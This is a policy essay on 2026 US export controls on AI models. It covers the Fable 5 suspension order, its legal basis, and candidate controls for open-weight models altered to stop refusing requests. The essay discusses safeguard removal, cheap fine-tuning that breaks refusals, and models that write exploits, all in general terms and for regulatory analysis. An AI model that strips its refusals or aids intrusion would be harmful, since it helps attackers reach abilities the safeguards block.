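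A reported way around the models' safeguards prompted the letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that another American company had warned senior officials that researchers could use this method to reach the hacking abilities the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But it said the letter gave no details and officials offered only verbal evidence, so outsiders can hardly judge who was right.

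Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Steptoe explains that the deemed export rule made users' nationality decisive. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to The Next Web (2026). If it had only blocked foreign internet addresses, foreigners living in the United States would still have had access. American customers also lost access, although the order did not restrict them.

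On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the requirement for Fable 5, the mass-market model. On the same day another AI developer, at the government's request, limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

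The department lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, subject to conditions. It had lasted 18 days.

The order was stricter than the 2025 rule in two respects. It restricted online access to models, which the rule had not done. The first letter to Anthropic also covered the company's own engineers, whereas the rule had exempted permanent employees of American companies from the deemed export requirement for weights.

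### Whether export law covers a model

The department cited two powers in its letter. One, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows it to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence on this ground for every foreign person in every country.

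The department can use these powers only over what export law covers, which is goods, software and technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that officials did not identify any item for which Mythos 5 or Fable 5 was necessary. Entry 4E091 had listed weights themselves, but BIS had never before treated a whole model as controlled technology. BIS's regulations do include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996, so the drafters can't have had systems like these in mind.

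The government may have a stronger argument than this, because know-how for developing intrusion software is already on the US control list, and a model that can write working exploits arguably contains some. Mayer Brown also suggests that officials may have meant to restrict what these particular models can produce, without claiming authority over AI models in general. But the exemption for reporting flaws and Licence Exception ACE already let most private recipients have such know-how without a licence, so the existing control would be hard to use as a justification for a requirement covering every foreign user of a general-purpose chatbot.

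The claim that remote access is an export looks weaker. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet was not an export if the customer did not receive technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS authority over remote access, and Mayer Brown infers from this that BIS did not already have that authority. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already claims.

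Fable 5 users see the model's answers but never its weights, whereas the Boston engineer's colleague reads the controlled source code itself on a screen. The government would have a stronger case for Anthropic employees who work directly on the weights or code.

BIS took a different approach in November 2026, when it tried to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence for chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to such companies. The licence requirement applies to the hardware, so BIS does not have to argue that renting it over the internet is an export.

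Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government over the June letter in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. The company had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The department lifted the requirement a week later, which gave the company most of what it had asked for. The court does not appear to have ruled, and it may never decide whether a model is technology or whether using one remotely is an export.

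### A letter compared with a draft

The draft rule of 2015 never took effect, largely because it drew almost 300 comments. The January 2025 rule was already in force when BIS invited comments, and the Federal Register (2025) records only 67. However, companies had four months to comply, and the new administration abandoned the rule before the deadline. The letter to Anthropic took effect at once, and nobody outside the government had a chance to comment.

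Officials would probably have learned a good deal from even a few days of consultation. Anthropic could have told them that it could not separate foreign users from American ones, so a control on foreigners would shut the models down for everybody. In 2015, companies such as VMware and Symantec explained problems of this kind before any harm was done, but in 2026 the department discovered the problem, or at least its scale, after the models were already offline.

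Consultation also takes time. If researchers really had found an easy way to turn Fable 5 into an attack tool, a 60-day comment period would have given attackers 60 days to use it. A letter is also quicker to correct. The department withdrew its requirement within three weeks, while the Wassenaar states took four years to fix their 2013 wording. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

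Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still publish a technical threshold that applies to every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models concern the government. They could not learn this from a letter addressed to a competitor.

### Open models after the letter

The June letter stopped access within hours because Anthropic held the only authorised copies of the weights. A similar letter could not have stopped access to a published model such as GLM-5.3, which people could download and alter themselves.

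An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing powerful models. In August the government announced a voluntary framework under which American developers submit closed models with the strongest hacking abilities for government testing. American open-weight models are exempt.

The government thus made the same distinction between closed and open models as BIS had in 2025, although the gap in ability between them had narrowed. The exemption spares small developers and research groups from a process designed for large companies. But testing before release is arguably more valuable for an open model, because its developer can't switch it off afterwards the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

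Americans also argued over the summer about whether to restrict Chinese open models. Export controls are poorly suited to this because they apply to what leaves the United States, and the weights of a Chinese model enter it. BIS could perhaps reach models trained on American chips, as it tried to in 2025, but the publication exclusion would still exempt them once their developers posted the weights. A restriction would more likely have to apply to American companies that host Chinese models, build products on them or sell access to them.

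People debating open models often had different concerns. Nathan Lambert opposed a ban on the models, while Chris McGuire was worried about the American companies that sell access to them. The government could regulate those companies and keep the weights legal to download.

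## Would a similar control work for models without safeguards?

Neither of the American controls on AI models applied to a published model that someone had altered so that it no longer refused requests. If BIS drafted an entry for such models with the same structure as the intrusion software entries and invited comments, the spyware record suggests what many of them would be. But that record comes from a trade with sellers, contracts and government customers, none of which most altered models have.

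### How the two problems compare

The same model can write working exploits for a hospital's security tester or for a thief. A control-list entry based on what the model can do would apply to both users, just as the 2013 entries applied to both testing frameworks and spyware consoles.

Export licensing suited the spyware trade in one respect, because an Italian official could ask who was buying from Hacking Team and block the sale. When someone gives an altered model away to strangers, there is no buyer for an official to assess, no contract for a prosecutor to find, and no revenue for the uploader to lose.

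The likely misusers are different too. Campaigners wanted to keep spyware from abusive governments, whose records officials could look up. Criminals and small extremist groups, which country charts don't list, are more likely to misuse a free model.

Delay is also more harmful with models than with exploits, because a vendor's update eventually makes an exploit useless. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an update to an open model helps only if the developers who build on it adopt it, and people who removed the safeguards on purpose won't put them back.

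Regulators have an advantage they lacked with hacking tools, because very few organisations can make the underlying models. A single tester can write an exploit in forty lines, whereas building a model like GLM-5.3 takes a large company and a great many chips. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names four of the most capable open models, all of them Chinese.

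The biggest models are also awkward to share. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At two bytes per weight, that is 5.6 terabytes, about 350 times the size of the 8-billion-weight models that people run at home. Compression can shrink the file considerably, but not enough to fit on a home computer's graphics card. Most people who want an altered version of such a model will need a host willing to store it and a company willing to run it.

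The location of developers makes an international control harder to apply to AI models than to spyware. In 2013 the best-known spyware companies were in Italy and Germany, both members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. China is not a member, so a new Wassenaar entry would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Russia is a member and could block the entry, as it has blocked others since 2022. The United States and the EU could still adopt a control on their own.

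China might also restrict open-weight models for its own reasons. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) examines a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping both encouraged open source and called for "security and controllability." Many people took the speech as a promise to keep publishing models regardless of the risk, but Chinese AI rules require officials to give development and security equal weight. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. A Chinese limit on the most capable releases would do more than any Wassenaar entry, though other governments can't count on one.

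### Five acts and three definitions

A proposed entry is easier to judge against particular cases. Suppose an open model writes exploits about as well as GLM-5.3. The person or company acting in each case below is in the United States:

- Someone with a pseudonymous account removes the model's refusals and uploads the altered copy to Hugging Face.
- A researcher in Pittsburgh makes a similar copy, decides that it is too dangerous to post, and sends it privately to a safety tester in Nairobi, who will measure how much it helps an attacker.
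- An academic publishes a paper on how refusal works inside the model, with enough detail for a reader to switch it off.
- A company in California runs an altered copy on its own servers and sells access to it.
- The developer publishes the original weights with the refusals in place.

A sensible control would not restrict the paper or the private copy, because both help people understand the danger and neither makes the model available to strangers. It would restrict the upload, and also the sale of access unless the company checks its customers. People disagree about whether it should cover the original release, and the answer depends on how dangerous one thinks the model is.

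The obvious control-list entry would cover weights modified to remove or weaken refusals, whether they are uploaded, hosted or kept privately. Like the 2013 definition of intrusion software, it would describe a technique that researchers also use. Sokhansanj's survey and the study by Lin and colleagues both depended on altered models.

The entry would also cover thousands of small models that mostly write stories. Its boundary would be hard to draw because models refuse to varying degrees. One of Sokhansanj's unaltered models complied with 39 percent of unsafe requests, while one altered version of GLM-5.3 still refused 7.5 percent of harmful ones. A developer who retrains a model to stop refusing requests from hospital security staff has also weakened its refusals. The entry would not cover the original GLM-5.3, although simple tricks got past its safeguards most of the time.

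Drafters would probably use the phrase "specially designed or modified", which creates another problem. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains that software generally meets this test when it serves the development, production or use of a listed item, for example by enabling a particular function. Removing refusals makes a model answer any user on any subject, rather than fitting it for a particular function.

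Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development. Basic algorithms have too many uses to indicate much about purpose, but training data indicates more because the developer selects and labels it with a goal in mind. Under this approach, a copy further trained on attack material could count as specially modified for attacks. A copy with only its refusals removed probably would not, although the entry was meant to cover such copies.

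Treating a model's weights as technology would not help much. Controls on technology apply only to information "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A copy with the safeguards removed contains almost the same information as the original, so it is hard to see how one could be required and the other not.

Measuring the modification by computing power also fails. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that EU guidelines impose legal duties on someone who modifies a general-purpose model only if the modification is significant. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. A modification that small falls far below any such threshold, as it did under entry 4E091.

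An entry could instead be based on measured capability and cover any model that builds working exploits for more than a set share of known flaws, whether or not it refuses requests. It would treat the original model and its altered copies alike, which makes sense because they have nearly the same abilities. It would not cover small models for fiction. It also would not cover models that help with fraud or write about child sexual abuse, because neither task takes much technical skill.

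Someone would have to choose the threshold, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Scores depend heavily on the test. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's main test. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test, but that test supplies the source code and a hint and, according to Maier, counts any success within three tries. An entry would have to specify which flaws, tools and hints the test uses and how many attempts it allows.

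A threshold for exploit-writing would also date quickly. Kimi K3 solved only a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test, so later models have room to improve, and they could make the threshold obsolete long before the Wassenaar states agreed to change it.

**Purpose or marketing.** An entry could cover models that someone designs, modifies or offers for breaking into computers without permission. It would not cover the private copy, the paper or the original release. The uploader could also avoid it by deleting a few words from the model's description, as Hugging Face's uneven removals suggest. A company selling access would find it harder to hide the model's purpose, because it needs to attract customers. But legitimate penetration testing is also called "offensive security", so officials would have to look beyond the advertising and check whether the company vets its customers.

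The table applies if the government has narrowed the publication exclusion to leave out model weights and treats remote use as an export.

| Act | Safeguards removed | Measured capability | Purpose or marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public upload of an altered copy | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the maker advertises it for attacks |
| Private copy for a foreign tester | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
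| Paper on how refusal works | Not covered, unless the entry extends to published know-how | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hosted access to an altered copy | Covered | Covered | Covered if the seller advertises it for attacks |
| Release of the original | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| *Covered wrongly* | The private copy; weak models for fiction | The private copy; arguably the original, which defenders also use | Honest services for penetration testers |
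| *Missed* | Originals with weak safeguards or none | Fraud and abuse that take little skill | Anyone who describes the model neutrally |

Without those two assumptions, most of the table would change. The exclusion would exempt the upload, the paper and the original release, and under BIS's old advisory opinions the hosted access wouldn't need a licence either. Under the first two definitions, only the private copy would still need one. The researcher in Pittsburgh could then avoid applying for a licence by posting the copy publicly. The 2015 draft gave people reporting flaws the same perverse incentive.

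Combining definitions would work better than relying on any single one. The control could cover models based on their capability and exempt testers based on their purpose, much as the 2017 amendments exempted vulnerability disclosure. Adding a test for removed refusals would gain little, because automated tools can recreate an altered copy if the original stays free to download.

### An exemption for testers

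Export rules may already be hindering AI safety testing. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how American companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the best specialists are foreign. If a model produces unpublished instructions for making ricin during a test, showing them to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco is a deemed export. Getting a licence can take a month or more, but companies are under competitive pressure to finish their tests within weeks. Companies can delay the product, keep foreign specialists out of the test or risk breaking the law.

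In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation. Like the companies that opposed the 2015 draft, OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules. Bloomfield and colleagues explain the legal problem convincingly but do not describe a test that a company cancelled because of it. Whether a company needs permission to share information with a foreign specialist depends partly on the specialist's nationality and on which department's rules apply. Under the Commerce Department's rules, companies can share certain biological know-how without a licence with people from the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which cooperates against chemical and biological weapons, but are more likely to need a licence for people from other countries. The State Department's rules on military technology make no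 such distinction for biological agents, so a company needs authorisation to share controlled information with almost any foreign specialist.

The same rules can encourage companies to test their models. If a public model gives controlled information to foreign users, the company may be responsible for the export, so it has a reason to check whether the model can produce such information.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to create a narrow exception for biosecurity tests. Approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without separate licences if they screened their staff, kept records and accepted audits. The specialists might have to come from countries on a low-risk list. These conditions would suit a large AI company, but the researcher in Pittsburgh might not work for an approved organisation, and Kenya might not be on the list.

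Copying the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions would not solve the Nairobi tester's problem. They protect reports to people who can fix a flaw, but she only wants to measure the danger. They also apply to know-how, not software, and she needs to send the model itself. An exemption for models would have to name evaluation as a permitted purpose and say that it covers the weights.

Government lawyers are unlikely to anticipate such details, so it matters when officials consult practitioners. Security practitioners joined the Wassenaar talks only in 2016, three years after the states had adopted the control. For altered models, officials could ask the people who test them for comments before adopting a control. These people are easy to find because they publish papers under their own names. Recent American practice is not encouraging. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, complains that as of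 October the government had still not released its framework for reviewing AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Are model weights speech?

If the US government narrowed the publication exclusion, it would probably have to defend the change in court. The First Amendment protects publishing, and American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring people to get permission before they publish. Requiring a licence for a public upload looks a lot like prior restraint.

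Programmers challenged the encryption export controls of the 1990s as restrictions on speech. In *Bernstein*, a federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that encryption source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a firm precedent.

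Weights may have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

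Other lawyers disagree. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to being pure speech because they are models of expressive activity. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives a good reason to doubt this. A chatbot may name Paul as the best Beatle when neither the user nor anyone at the company thinks so, and it is hard to see whose message that is. *AI Safety Laws* still accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional.

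Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for the person who uploads an altered copy, since hardly anyone downloads a model's weights to read them. It doesn't help the government restrict the academic's paper, because an explanation of how refusal works is speech under any theory, even if a reader can use it to remove safeguards. An entry on know-how that covered published papers would therefore be the easiest part of the control to challenge.

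Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is good advice, because a rule written that way could survive whether or not courts treat weights as speech. The Supreme Court's 1965 ruling on film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*, gives an idea of what such protections involve. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. The letter that shut down Fable 5 gave no details of the danger and would not come close to that standard.

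Regulating the sale of access raises fewer difficulties of this kind. A law can make a company check its customers and keep records without stopping anyone from publishing a model or a paper.

### Where a control could work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is useful if few people act there, the government can reach them, and they know something about the risk. The original developer, the host, the seller of access and the recipient meet these conditions to different extents.

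#### The original developer

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data before releasing a model. Removing the model's refusals later does not give it the missing knowledge.

Moonshot tried this in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a report for The Next Web, writes that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its new open model. Moonshot then compared the result with other models on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

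| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier explains that the hacking ability had come from security content in the general training data and from security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises and gets rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing the program, so those tasks probably still taught the model a good deal about exploits.

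Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, and a score below DeepSeek's meets that modest goal. The cuts matter little to an attacker, because DeepSeek's model is also free to download. Filtering by one company does more good if its competitors also filter.

Filtering may also work better for whole fields of science than for hacking, although Casper and colleagues caution that it is still unclear how effective any safeguard for open models will be.

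Export law is a poor way to make developers filter. It doesn't cover Moonshot's decision to publish in Beijing, and the publication exclusion limits its use against American developers. Ordinary regulation of releases would work better. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but would still require their developers to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes that developers assess the risks of each model under independent oversight. Most models would stay open to everyone, while a model that could help design a biological weapon might go only to vetted researchers.

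Both proposals would restrain American companies, which don't currently make the leading open models. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. Good American models might win over ordinary users and businesses, but an attacker would have no reason to switch.

#### The host

Hugging Face, an American company, stores most of the altered copies that researchers have counted. It doesn't know who will misuse them, but it can usually tell which model a copy comes from. Makers tend to name the original model, and Lin and colleagues were able to trace how thousands of models were related. A government could therefore practically limit the duty to a short published list of highly capable models. Hosts would have to take down altered copies of those models or release them only to identified users, and the thousands of other models would be exempt.

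Other hosts already store many of the same models and would get some of the traffic. Moving a 16-gigabyte file to one of them is trivial, but it is harder to find a host that will store several terabytes for free and enough people willing to download them.

Such a duty would regulate platforms rather than exports, so it could apply wherever the person downloading the model is.

#### The seller of access

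A company that rents out an altered model most resembles a spyware vendor. Officials can find the company, and it can see what its customers ask the model unless it chooses not to look.

Export law may apply to such a company even if remote access to its model doesn't count as an export. An article in Just Security points out that the US definition of technology covers the information needed to develop a controlled item, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If so, the company may be exporting technology each time its model gives a foreign customer instructions for building intrusion software. Mayer Brown says that treating remote access itself as an export would extend dual-use controls to a wide range of activity they have historically not covered.

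The argument has limits in practice. Licence Exception ACE lets most private customers receive such know-how unless the seller has reason to expect misuse, and a company that keeps no records of prompts or answers would have trouble knowing what it had exported. A domestic law requiring customer checks and records would be simpler, and it would also cover American criminals, to whom export law does not apply.

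The company could leave the country, as some spyware firms may have done. It doesn't need to be in California if it builds on Chinese weights. But it would still need a large number of chips, and many of its customers would still be American businesses that don't want to pay a blacklisted supplier. The measures the United States used against NSO would work at least as well against this company.

#### The recipient

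A catch-all control would do little about public uploads, because the uploader doesn't know who downloads the file. The researcher in Pittsburgh knows who will receive her copy, so she could easily follow a recipient-based rule, but the rule would seldom catch anyone dangerous.

Brockmann's own proposals cover cases with a known customer. He suggests that states say more clearly which uses of AI should require a licence, add entries for particular sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, and extend military end-use controls to customers who might use a model to violate human rights. Companies that make AI for armies and police forces often build it from specialised data, which makes it easier to classify. The lessons of spyware controls, including that governments may still license sales to abusive customers, apply quite directly to this trade but much less to a general-purpose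 model that anyone can download.

### Friction and displacement

Supporters of a control can admit that experts would evade it, because most people who download an altered model are not experts. A login page, a missing file or a request for identification will stop some of them. A scammer who has to learn how to remove refusals may give up or settle for a worse tool. Twenty accounts supplied most of the downloads in Sokhansanj's survey, so even a clumsy rule could affect many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up over time, and by the same reasoning small reductions have some value.

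Gomes opposes restrictions on open models but accepts that a different measure can be worthwhile even if some people evade it. He wants chips with built-in security that would let outsiders check what the chips are doing. He concedes that sophisticated users would find ways around it, but notes that "door locks do not prevent all burglaries". The same argument seems to apply to a model host.

His chip proposals are also a poor fit for models with their safeguards removed. One would log training runs above a set size, but removing refusals takes far too little computing to reach that size. Another would tie the most capable models to approved machines so that nobody could copy them freely, but then they would no longer be open in the sense he defends.

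Gomes argues against restrictions on the grounds that if governments block access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels and foreign suppliers that nobody can audit. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent knew or suspected that their employees used forbidden AI tools. Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but not how many gave up, which anyone who supports restrictions for the friction they add would want to know.

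The displacement argument is persuasive as it applies to researchers, because nearly everything they know about altered models comes from public pages on Hugging Face. If the copies moved to private chat groups, there might be fewer of them, but researchers could no longer trace where they came from.

Displacement is also a more serious objection to controls on original models than to controls on altered ones. Gomes writes that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, so for much of the world an open model is the only advanced AI that people can run under their own laws. Shutting down American open models would steer those countries towards Chinese ones, according to another article in Just Security. A clinic in one of those countries may well depend on an open model, but it has much less need for a copy altered to help with ransomware.

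A similar control would burden defenders too, as the spyware controls did, but there is little evidence of how many security testers rely on models with their safeguards removed. It would more clearly affect the researchers who study such models, though they are few enough that an exemption could protect nearly all of them.

How much a control would hinder users rather than push them elsewhere probably depends on the size of the model. A small model can't add much to what a capable criminal knows, anyone can alter it on a cheap laptop, and copies are everywhere, so a control would annoy many people to little effect. Most people who want to use a model with several trillion weights have to go through a host and a company with a data centre. A rule for either would be much harder to avoid, at least until hardware gets cheaper or smaller models gain the same abilities.
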